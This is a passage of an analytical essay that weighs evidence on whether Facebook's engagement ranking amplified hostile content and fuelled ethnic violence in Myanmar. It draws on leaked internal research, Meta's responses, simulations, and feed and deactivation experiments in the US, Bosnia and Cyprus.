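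Instagram is a useful check on any general rule. The owner, the country and the election were the same, and removing the ranking did not reduce uncivil content at all. Still, for hostile posts on Facebook itself, this is the best published experiment, and it supports the amplification claim. (It found no significant change in political attitudes, which is a matter for the next link in the chain.)

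### What simulations can add

An experiment on a few thousand people cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, so some researchers build artificial networks and change the ranking there. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) simulates a network based on French political Twitter in the autumn of 2021. On each simulated day, every user publishes messages and shares some of those they have read. The recommender learns which messages each user is likely to share and puts them at the top of that user's feed. Users share messages that are close to their own opinions, move towards an opinion once they have shared it, and stop following accounts they disagree with too often. They are also more likely to stop and read a negative message than a neutral one.

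The recommenders optimized only for engagement showed users up to 300% more negative content than a chronological feed did. The most toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population.

The researchers built a taste for negative messages into the model, using an estimate from real tweets, so a recommender that learns people's tastes was bound to find it. The simulation's new results are the size of the effect after the feedback loops have run for a while, and the finding that even a slight taste for negativity is enough to start them. The 300% figure is the top of a range across several recommenders that the researchers had to invent because Twitter's inputs were secret, so it is not an estimate for Twitter. Negative messages also include ones that aren't hateful, such as complaints about pensions.

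Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They tested month by month whether it reproduced users' behavior better than simply assuming that people would retweet exactly as they had the month before. It did in every month except March 2020, when Covid-19 broke out in Italy. In the model, a chronological feed spread users' attention more widely and made audiences less segregated, but the researchers did not measure hostility. The failure in March 2020 matters here because an outbreak of ethnic violence is also a sudden shock from outside the platform, and it is the period the model would most need to describe.

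Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and ran it in simulation on tweets about the 2024 US election, to find which part of the ranking gave an advantage to tweets linking to unreliable websites. Changing the weights did little to reduce that advantage and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink under a rule that held a tweet back until the software predicted enough replies and quotations, which the researchers treat as signs of thought. The rule may work against misinformation because unreliable tweets in their data drew relatively few replies. But it could easily favor hostile posts, which often draw many replies, few of them thoughtful.

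### The Global Witness test in Myanmar

Evidence from Myanmar itself is much thinner. In 2021, soon after the army seized power and Facebook banned it from the platform, researchers at the campaign group Global Witness liked a Myanmar military fan page that did not appear to break Facebook's rules, then looked at the pages Facebook suggested next. Three of the first five contained posts that did break the rules, for example by inciting or glorifying violence, according to The Guardian's *Facebook's role in Myanmar and Ethiopia under new scrutiny*.

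Facebook's software recommended pages with violent content to one account that had only liked a permitted page, which is enough to prove that this can happen. The company said at the time that its staff were working around the clock to keep the platform safe. The user had not followed the recommended pages, so the usual defence, that people see what they have signed up for, does not apply.

The test cannot show how often this happened. The researchers started from a military fan page, so the five pages were not a random sample of what Facebook might have suggested. Even if they had been, three out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

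The test also lacked a comparison. If most popular pro-military pages in Myanmar contained such posts in 2021, a list of the largest pages or a search by hand might also have turned up three out of five. To measure amplification, the researchers would have needed many accounts, including some that liked other kinds of page, and a second way of choosing suggestions. They also tested page suggestions, not the ranking of the feed. Global Witness' *Myanmar's military massacred civilians. Facebook's algorithm amplified pro-military misleading and violent content* concluded that Facebook's algorithms were "actively promoting" rule-breaking content. That is a fair description of what its researchers saw, but it doesn't show whether a different recommender would have promoted less.

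Facebook replied that it "proactively" detected 99% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, according to *Myanmar: Facebook promotes content urging violence against coup protesters*. This figure doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 100, including 99 that its software found before anyone complained. Facebook could then report a 99% rate even though 900 of the messages stayed up.

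### From American feeds to Burmese and Amharic ones

Almost all the comparisons above involve Americans arguing about politics in English. They show that ranking for engagement does increase hostile content in some feeds, by roughly a third to three quarters in the studies that report percentages. The effect could have been weaker or stronger in Burmese, or in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, because those settings differ from the American one in several ways, some of which would weaken the effect and others strengthen it.

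Moderation is the most important reason American audits may not apply to countries like Myanmar. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified in 2021 that engagement ranking is dangerous without integrity systems, the software and staff that find harmful posts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ranking alone would double people's exposure to hostile posts compared with a chronological feed, and that demotion cuts exposure to any post the classifier flags by 80%. If an English classifier flags 70% of hostile posts, exposure is 2 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 0.88 times that of a chronological feed. If a Burmese classifier flags only 5%, the same ranking formula results in 2 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20), or 1.92 times the exposure of a chronological feed. American audits measure ranking and demotion together, so they may well understate the effect of ranking where demotion barely works.

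The supply of hostile posts matters too. A 39% increase adds about 1.5 percentage points to a feed that is 3.9% toxic, but would add almost 8 points to one that is 20% toxic.

Other differences could make amplification smaller. A ranking can favour hostile posts only if they draw more reactions than other posts, and an attack on a small minority may start fewer arguments than an attack on half the electorate. A chronological feed might also show more hostile posts in Myanmar than in America, if nationalist pages there posted more often than other pages. The American studies cannot show how these effects balance.

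An aid worker who received death threats after a Facebook post about him went viral told Amnesty International in 2022 what he had seen on the platform in 2017. Michael, a pseudonym, said that the comments with the most reactions appeared first and that "people saw the vilest content the most". He remembered seeing nobody in the feed who promoted calm. His account fits what the audits would predict for a place with weak moderation. But he was describing the order of comments as well as the order of the feed, and he saw only the version Facebook showed him, so he could not tell how many of the same posts he would have seen in a chronological feed.

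## What Facebook's own research found

Facebook could make the comparison that Michael could not, because it could record what each user saw and change the ranking for some users but not others. Its staff ran such tests for years, and some of the results have leaked.

### Where the documents come from

The first large set of findings became public in May 2020, when the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described internal presentations from 2016 to 2018. A year later Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left the company. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also gave redacted copies of the documents to Congress, and 17 American news organisations reviewed those copies,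 according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. The collection, known as the Facebook Papers, contains more than 1,300 documents, some of which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

The complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors, so Haugen's lawyers had good reason to pick documents that contradicted the company's public statements. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane concedes that dissenting views from inside the company are probably missing.

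Trials in 2026 have made more documents public, but mostly about children. In a federal case in California, a group of states accuses Meta of harming young users' mental health by designing Facebook and Instagram to keep them scrolling, according to OPB's *The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court* (2026). In these documents, the evidence most relevant to ranking and hostility is that teenagers on Instagram were more likely than adults to see harmful content, including hate and violence (MLex, 2026). That compares two age groups on the same platform, so it doesn't show what effect a different ranking would have had.

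### The 2016 presentation on extremist groups

Only one of the main documents dates from before the 2017 atrocities, a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, on large political groups in Germany. Extremist content, much of it racist or conspiratorial, was thriving in more than a third of the groups she examined. Most of these were private or secret. Lee wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", and concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem."

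The 64% is probably the share of joins that came from clicking on a suggestion. Some of those people would have found the group anyway, through a search or a friend. If a quarter of them would have, the tools were responsible for 48% of joins, not 64%. Horwitz and Seetharaman also give no figure for ordinary groups. If suggestions also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, the software was enlarging groups of every kind and did not particularly favor extremist ones.

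Even so, the extremist groups would have had fewer members without the suggestions. This is good evidence for the amplification claim if the alternative is a Facebook that suggests no groups, but it has no bearing on the order of posts in the feed. Other employees told the Journal that the problem was not unique to Germany, but the article includes no figures for other countries.

Lee also found that a small set of hyperactive users had disproportionate influence in the groups. Facebook's engagement metrics made this worse across the platform, since someone who reacted to 1,500 posts influenced the ranking more than someone who reacted to 15. Some of the busiest accounts were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, proposed a change called "Sparing Sharing" to reduce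 the spread of posts that hyperactive users favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against organised manipulation. Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%.

### Studies of the 2018 ranking change

The shift to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in January 2018 did some of what the company wanted. Hagey and Horwitz reported that tests that August showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

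Data scientists later blamed the weight that the new ranking gave to reshared posts. They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Another internal report, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, found that links that drew more negative comments tended to get more traffic. Both findings are observational, and a shocking story might attract readers and angry comments under any ranking. The findings support the amplification claim only when combined with the ranking formula, which gave reshares and comments many more points than likes.

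Research on the "angry" reaction has the same limit. Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 data scientists found the reaction was "much more frequent" on civic misinformation, toxic civic posts and false health claims. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given all the new reactions the same extra weight, so it had not singled out anger for promotion. That is a fair point about intent, but a uniform weight can still favour hostile posts, as it did the invented rumour.

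The best-known evidence on how publishers responded is an April 2019 report by Facebook researchers who had visited political parties in the European Union. In the report, a Polish party estimated that 80% of its posts had become negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

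Independent data only partly support the parties' accounts. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, studied the official pages of Polish parties for an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). Negative posts seemed to do better after 2018. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and Law and Justice's main page became more positive after 2018. The parties may have made their attacks elsewhere, since much of the online fighting took place on pages with no official link to them. Batorski's data therefore support the idea that negative posts began to do better more than the idea that the change made parties more negative. Public data also show only reactions and shares, not how many people saw a post.

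### The memo on platform mechanics

The most quoted sentence in the Facebook Papers is "The mechanics of our platform are not neutral." It comes from a 2019 document connected with an internal report called "What is Collateral Damage?" Most sources date the document to August, but BNN Bloomberg gives December. Kissane treats the sentence as part of the report, while the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products* attributes it to an employee commenting on the report. The writer's name and job are not public.

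The writer claimed to have "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech, divisive political speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. The writer added that if the integrity teams took a hands-off approach, the company would be actively promoting such material, though not necessarily on purpose. The published passage refers to evidence "from a variety of sources" but contains no data, so it is best read as the opinion of someone with access to the research. It supports the amplification claim and shows that at least one employee thought the research strong enough to justify a blunt warning.

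A 2020 post, "Facebook and responsibility", argued that because the software has to give every post a score, "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed". This is true of any ranked feed, including one that pushes hateful posts to the bottom. The argument makes Facebook partly responsible for the order of posts, but it doesn't show that the order increased anyone's exposure to hatred.

### The test account in India

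On 4 February 2019 a Facebook researcher opened an account with no friends to see the platform as a resident of Kerala, in southern India, might see it. *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021) reports that for three weeks the researcher used the account to follow every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or visit a page. In an internal report that month, quoted by Hindutva Watch, the researcher described the feed as a "near constant barrage of polarizing nationalistic content, misinformation, and violence and gore".

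During those weeks a militant attack in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers and brought India close to war with Pakistan, as PBS noted. Nationalist anger would have filled almost any Indian feed that month, however it was ranked. The researcher had only one account and no comparison, so she could not separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the crisis. Accepting every suggestion was also unusual behaviour, and the account had no friends whose posts would have diluted those from pages and groups.

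No such crisis could explain the result of a similar test in the United States. Employees created an account that followed a few established conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook began suggesting polarising pages within a day and conspiracy pages after two. Together the tests show that the recommender could quickly lead a new user to extreme material. They don't show how many real users it led there, or whether any of them became more hostile. In a May 2019 note reported by KION, Facebook researchers described India's general election that spring as "surprisingly quiet" and credited the nearly 300 staff who had worked on it.

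### Tests that changed the ranking

Stronger evidence comes from tests in which Facebook changed the software for some users and compared them with others.

In February 2018 a researcher turned off almost all feed ranking for 0.05% of users, probably about a million people. Engagement fell sharply, but Facebook made more money from advertising, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money* quotes the report as saying that users also hid 50% more posts and that posts from groups rose to the top. People hide dull posts as well as hateful ones, so the increase is weak evidence about hostility. But an unranked feed isn't necessarily safe. If the busiest groups in a country are hostile, removing the ranking could show people more of their posts.

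The tests of "downstream MSI", the points for predicted engagement further along a chain of reshares, are more relevant. In early tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts, as Facebook did in spring 2020, reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want to launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The tests support the amplification claim for falsehoods, but Hagey and Horwitz do not report the size of the effect, or any effect on hateful posts.

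After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", with no loss of activity. Merrill and Oremus do not make clear whether this was a controlled comparison or a before-and-after one. If it was before-and-after, Facebook's other changes to the weights in the same period could explain part of the improvement.

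The test that comes closest to the subject of ethnic violence is an undated plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. It builds on the spring 2020 change, and Haugen left in May 2021, so an employee must have written it between those dates. A team working on "societal violence" wanted to know which of three changes would do most to reduce inflammatory posts in countries at risk:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
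- demoting posts that had already passed through at least two reshares
- dropping downstream MSI for all posts, not only civic and health ones

The team planned to run the test for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would give each change to 1% of users and keep another 1% as a control group. The changes don't require software that understands the local language, so the team favoured them for places where Facebook's classifiers and fact-checkers missed a lot.

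An earlier study helps explain the interest in long reshare chains. It found that 65% of views of false photos came after two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of content from pages, according to Social Media Today. In a comment on the plan, a colleague asked whether the evidence on reshares came only from the United States. An employee replied that Facebook had already demoted distant reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had "seen them to be effective at reducing inflammatory content". This one-line summary has no figures, and the published plan doesn't include results either.

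If the results exist, they could show whether these parts of the ranking amplified inflammatory posts in fragile countries, but they could not show an effect on violence. Facebook would have assigned users one by one, so a town with 10,000 users would have had about 100 in each group, all living alongside one another. If a mob formed there, it would count equally for every version of the feed. To detect such an effect, Facebook would have had to give different feeds to whole towns or regions.

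### How much hateful material Facebook removed

The documents contain stronger evidence of failures in moderation than of harm from ranking. One internal estimate found that Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech on the platform, perhaps closer to 3%, and about 0.6% of posts that contained violence or incitement. In Afghanistan, it acted against 0.23% of hate speech. Platformer's *The tier list* reported that Facebook had no software to detect misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three in its highest risk category in 2020.

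Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied in October 2021 that the prevalence of hate speech was only 0.05% and had halved in nine months. Prevalence is the share of views that go to hateful posts, so it can be low even when nearly all such posts stay up. It is also a global average. A country with 0.5% of the world's views could have 20 times the average prevalence and contribute only 0.005 percentage points to the 0.05% total.

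Facebook also turned off safety measures for a subset of users in an experiment. Those users saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and shocking content, which is direct evidence that the measures reduced exposure to such content where they worked.

These findings support the moderation claim. So does Haugen's one complaint specifically about ethnic violence, which rests mainly on Facebook's poor coverage of languages other than English. However, in testimony reported by The Guardian (2021), Haugen said that engagement ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence" in countries such as Ethiopia. This is the ranking-causation claim, which goes well beyond what the documents measured.

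### Meta's replies

Zuckerberg mainly complained that journalists had picked documents selectively to create a false picture. In August 2026, a senior Meta analyst similarly warned a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret the company's research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The complaint has some merit, because nobody outside Meta can tell whether unpublished studies contradict a published one. But selection doesn't make a particular finding false, and only Meta can release the rest of its research.

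The company also argued that the documents lacked context. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokeswoman noted that polarisation had not risen everywhere Facebook was popular. These are good answers to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but national trends can't confirm or refute its researchers' narrower claim that particular features gave harmful posts more reach. Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, later cited the experiments on the 2020 American election as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation, though those experiments measured American attitudes rather than ethnic violence.

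Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers dislike appearing next to it. The 2018 test, in which advertising revenue rose without ranking, fits this defence better than it fits the usual claim that the company was motivated by greed. However, Facebook often treated engagement as a goal in itself, as with Zuckerberg's condition for the downstream MSI change. Software can also promote anger without anyone intending it to.

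Meta's strongest reply is that it took counter-measures. Facebook's *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019) reports that by 2019 the company was demoting some potentially inflammatory posts in countries at risk of conflict, and that its work covered Burmese and Sinhala. After a second whistleblower wrote of having been "a party to genocide" by working for Facebook, the company answered that its approach in Myanmar was "fundamentally different from what it was in 2017", as Corbett reported. This defends its later conduct. The company had already conceded in 2018 that "we weren't doing enough" in the earlier period to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence.

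### The missing measurements

| Evidence | Method | What it measured | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist groups, 2016 | Observational | Routes by which people joined | Amplification, by group suggestions |
| Reshares and angry reactions, 2018–2019 | Observational | How common harmful posts were | Amplification, indirectly |
| Visits to European parties, 2019 | Interviews | What parties said about their posts | Amplification, through what people write |
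| "Not neutral" memo, 2019 | Employee's opinion | Nothing directly | Amplification |
| India test account, 2019 | One account, no control | Content of one feed | Amplification, weakly |
| Feed without ranking, 2018 | Experiment | Engagement, hidden posts, revenue | None directly |
| Less downstream MSI, by 2020 | Internal tests | Spread of false content | Amplification of falsehoods |
| Reshare changes, 2020–2021 | Randomized plan, no published results | Inflammatory posts and misinformation | None until results appear |
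| Safety measures turned off | Experiment | Harmful posts shown | Moderation |
| Removal estimates | Observational | Share of hate speech removed | Moderation |

None of this evidence measures violence as an outcome, or the effect of ranking in Myanmar in 2016 or 2017. The closest it comes to violence is an employee's guess about the effect of moderation, quoted by Kissane, that Facebook was "likely having little (if any) impact on violence". Even there, "violence" may just mean violent posts.

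Meta could fill part of the gap if it kept records of what users in Myanmar saw in those years. Researchers could take the posts available to each user, sort them newest first, and count how many hateful ones would have appeared near the top. That would test the amplification claim directly, although it would miss the effect of years of ranking on what people wrote and whom they followed. The data would have to include the posts and pages that Facebook later deleted, since the worst material is likely to be among them.

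Researchers would need more data to test whether Facebook's ranking caused violence. They would need daily exposure figures for each township to compare with the dates and places of attacks. They would also need to know whether Facebook ever changed the ranking in some parts of Myanmar before others, or kept a group of users there on an older version. The dates when Facebook limited reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia would allow a similar study in those countries. Meta could publish the figures as area totals without exposing anyone's account. A regulator might also obtain them. In January 2025, Amnesty International and others asked the SEC to open a formal investigation into what Meta had told investors about its role in Myanmar (Amnesty International, 2025).

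## Whether changing the feed changes feelings about other groups

Facebook's leaked research mostly covers what users saw, not how it affected them. The best evidence on those effects comes from academics who changed people's feeds and then asked how they felt about another group. In most of these experiments, the other group is an American political party. Researchers call dislike of its supporters, relative to one's own side, affective polarisation. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

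### The 2020 election experiments

Guess and colleagues ran an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020 that gave some American users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. The change cut uncivil content on Facebook by 43% but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or other political attitudes. Other experiments on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election limited reshared posts, demoted posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads, and they did not change polarisation either. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe these null results as robust in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

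Facebook's ranked feed, the comparison in Guess and colleagues' experiment, changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. The ranked feed may therefore have looked better in the experiment than it usually was. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, makes the same complaint about Meta's other academic collaborations.

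Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues thought this was not enough, because the comparison had changed partway through. The correction could be large for misinformation, where Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the 24% fall had applied throughout the experiment, the difference under the usual ranking would have been only about 22% (0.59/0.76 ≈ 0.78). But the fall began around election day, about 40 days into the 90-day study, so the true correction may be smaller.

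The criticism matters less for the results on attitudes. The emergency measures could have hidden an effect on polarisation by making the ranked feed calmer than usual, and so more like the chronological one. But the two Facebook feeds still differed substantially in uncivil content over the three months, and this did not detectably change how people felt about the other party. The experiment is still good evidence that removing the ranking for three months had little effect on average feelings, but it cannot show what Facebook's usual ranking would have done in the tense weeks after the vote.

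Gauthier and colleagues found a similar result on X in 2023 without the company's involvement. When they moved people from the chronological feed to the ranked one, a combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by −0.004 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to +0.03, calculated from the reported p-value). But these people's views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, they became more hostile to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

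This asymmetry is a reason for caution about the 2020 feed experiment, which only switched the ranking off. Its participants had used ranked feeds for years and still followed accounts they had found through them, so any effect of the ranking on their opinions could have persisted after it was switched off. But this explains the null result on hostility less well, since even switching the ranking on did not change affective polarisation on X.

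### Experiments that target hostile posts

A chronological feed changes many things besides the amount of hostility people see. Newer experiments instead use a browser extension, which participants install, to intercept the feed and alter specific kinds of post before they appear. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España thought the method itself was important because researchers can use it without a platform's cooperation.

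In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used such an extension on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for partisan violence. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up about 11% of participants' feeds. They pushed these posts down some people's feeds for seven days and, in a parallel experiment, added more of them to other people's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

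| Difference from the control group (95% interval) | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 points (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 points (−4.5 to −0.6) |
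| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 points (2.1 to 8.2) |

These changes are small, since all the scales run from 0 to 100, and the intervals for warmth after the experiment only just exclude zero. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers could no longer detect the effects on anger in the survey after the experiment.

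Removing nearly all the hostile posts changed feelings about as much as adding 23% more, so it is hard to tell from these results how feelings depend on the amount of exposure. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics, so they may have affected readers more than the posts the extension demoted. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the intervals are so wide.

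The study also does not establish that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues infer that X's ranking probably already amplifies hostile political posts, because participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts. But they found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. On that evidence, an engagement ranking would favour political posts in general rather than hostile ones. Audits that compare the posts shown in ranked and chronological feeds are better evidence of whether ranking amplifies hostility.

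The largest experiment of this kind is the one that Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 Americans either to the usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion
- doing the same while also moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
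- replacing political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics

Averaged over the five alternatives, the changes reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about 0.05. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Two alternatives had statistically significant effects by themselves: adding news (0.044), and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones (0.042). Promoting constructive posts alone did not, so the demotions may have mattered, although the difference between those two versions could be due to chance.

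The evidence for a real effect is moderate. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one result passed the 5% threshold. The estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, but they shared one control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted all five. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout was similar across the groups. The extension did not work on phones, so participants still saw unaltered feeds there, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

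Stray and colleagues also asked participants how justified it was for their own party to use violence for political ends, and when it was acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders. These questions bear more directly on violence than a feeling thermometer does. Changing the feed had no significant effect on the answers, and the researchers also found no effect on empathy with the other party.

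The null results can be reconciled with the positive ones. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations falls well within the interval from the 2023 experiment on X. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small by comparing two equal groups, researchers would need about 43,000 people in total, although surveying everyone before and after can reduce that number considerably. The 2024 experiment on Bluesky was far too small to detect it. In the published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a referee warned beforehand that the plan could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or more, much larger than field experiments on algorithms usually find.

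Rankings designed to reduce hostility can probably do so slightly. But experiments on Meta's platforms and on X that directly compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed did not find that engagement ranking made people more hostile.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

Feelings about a party may be a poor guide to feelings about an ethnic group. People choose their party but not their ethnicity, and some scholars think people therefore blame others more for their politics than for their ethnicity. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) measured ethnic attitudes directly in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s.

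The researchers chose the week of 7 to 14 July 2019, around the annual remembrance of the Srebrenica genocide, when discussion of the war intensifies. They recruited Facebook users who followed at least one Bosnian news or political page, and randomly assigned 556 of them to deactivate their accounts for the week or keep using Facebook as usual. They monitored the accounts, and more than 98% of those who had deactivated stayed off Facebook. The final survey was completed by 159 people in the deactivation group and 194 in the group that kept using it.

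Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook had lower regard for other ethnic groups, by 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.45). The researchers had predicted an improvement. Those who left felt colder towards other groups and seemed less willing to cooperate with them, though the evidence on cooperation was weaker. Their opinions of other groups' traits barely changed.

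The researchers' explanation is that people who left Facebook lost contact with other groups and spent more time among their own. Participants who deactivated their accounts reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one group, those friends and relatives probably do too, and they may well have talked about the war during the remembrance. The three groups understand each other's language, and Facebook may have been one of the few places where people in such a town read posts by members of another group or saw a friend getting on with them.

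If this is right, leaving Facebook should do the most harm where people rarely meet other groups in person. Asimovic and colleagues used the 2013 census to split participants' towns at the median level of ethnic diversity. Leaving Facebook lowered regard for other groups in the less diverse towns and had no detectable effect in the more diverse ones. Three measures of diversity produced the same pattern, but they are not independent confirmations because they all described the same people and towns. The researchers also devised this analysis after seeing the surprising main result. According to Hendrix's *New research on Facebook use in Bosnia and Herzegovina underscores complexity*, Andrew Guess, who led the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, said the study showed the need to consider relations between groups offline.

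Dropout could have produced some of the effect. After learning their assignment, 92 people in the deactivation group did not confirm in time that they would take part, compared with 64 in the control group. The people who dropped out of each group looked similar in the first survey. But if those with the warmest attitudes to other ethnic groups were also the least willing to give up Facebook, their absence from the deactivation group would have made leaving Facebook look harmful.

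Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, repeated the test in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. They did not reproduce the main Bosnian result and could not rule out that leaving Facebook had no effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*.

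The Bosnian finding is therefore too uncertain to support a general claim that Facebook improves ethnic relations. But if a week or so of ordinary Facebook use were making people more hostile, one would expect attitudes to improve when people stopped using it, and neither experiment found that. This is evidence about the access claim, not about ranking. A ranked Facebook could be worse for ethnic relations than a chronological one and still better than a week of conversation within one's own group. The contact explanation also depends on people seeing the other group's own posts, which doesn't happen for someone whose feed contains only attacks on a minority.

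### Averages and extremes

A few people can commit a great deal of violence without any change in the average person. Suppose a feed's ranking moves one user in 1,000 from completely rejecting violence to completely supporting it, and affects nobody else. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support would rise by 0.1 points. A survey of 3,000 people whose answers had a standard deviation of 20 points would measure the average to within about 0.7 points, so it would almost certainly miss the effect. But Myanmar had about 15 million Facebook users in 2017, and one in 1,000 of them would be 15,000 people.

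A small shift that affects everyone equally can have a larger proportional effect at the extremes. If hostility follows a bell curve, about 1,350 people in a million are more than three standard deviations above the average. If everyone moved up by 0.027 standard deviations, the size of the effect Stray and colleagues found, that number would rise by 9%, to about 1,475. Violence would not necessarily rise by 9% too. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence, and the people with the coldest feelings are not necessarily the ones who attack anyone.

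Surveys may also miss the people most likely to take part in violence. Someone prepared to join a mob may be less likely to install a researcher's browser extension and fill in questionnaires for weeks. But such a person may also be so hostile already that a different feed wouldn't change how they feel.

The experiments were also short, lasting between a week and six months, whereas people in Myanmar had used Facebook for years by 2017. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would add up to 0.3 in five years if it recurred every six months, but would remain 0.03 if feelings settled at a new level. Stray and colleagues think their experiment lasted long enough for feelings to settle, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. But that experience comes from ordinary changes to platforms, not from years of propaganda against a minority. Piccardi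 and colleagues compare the size of their effect to about three years of rising animosity between American parties, which doesn't mean that feeds caused three years' worth of the rise.

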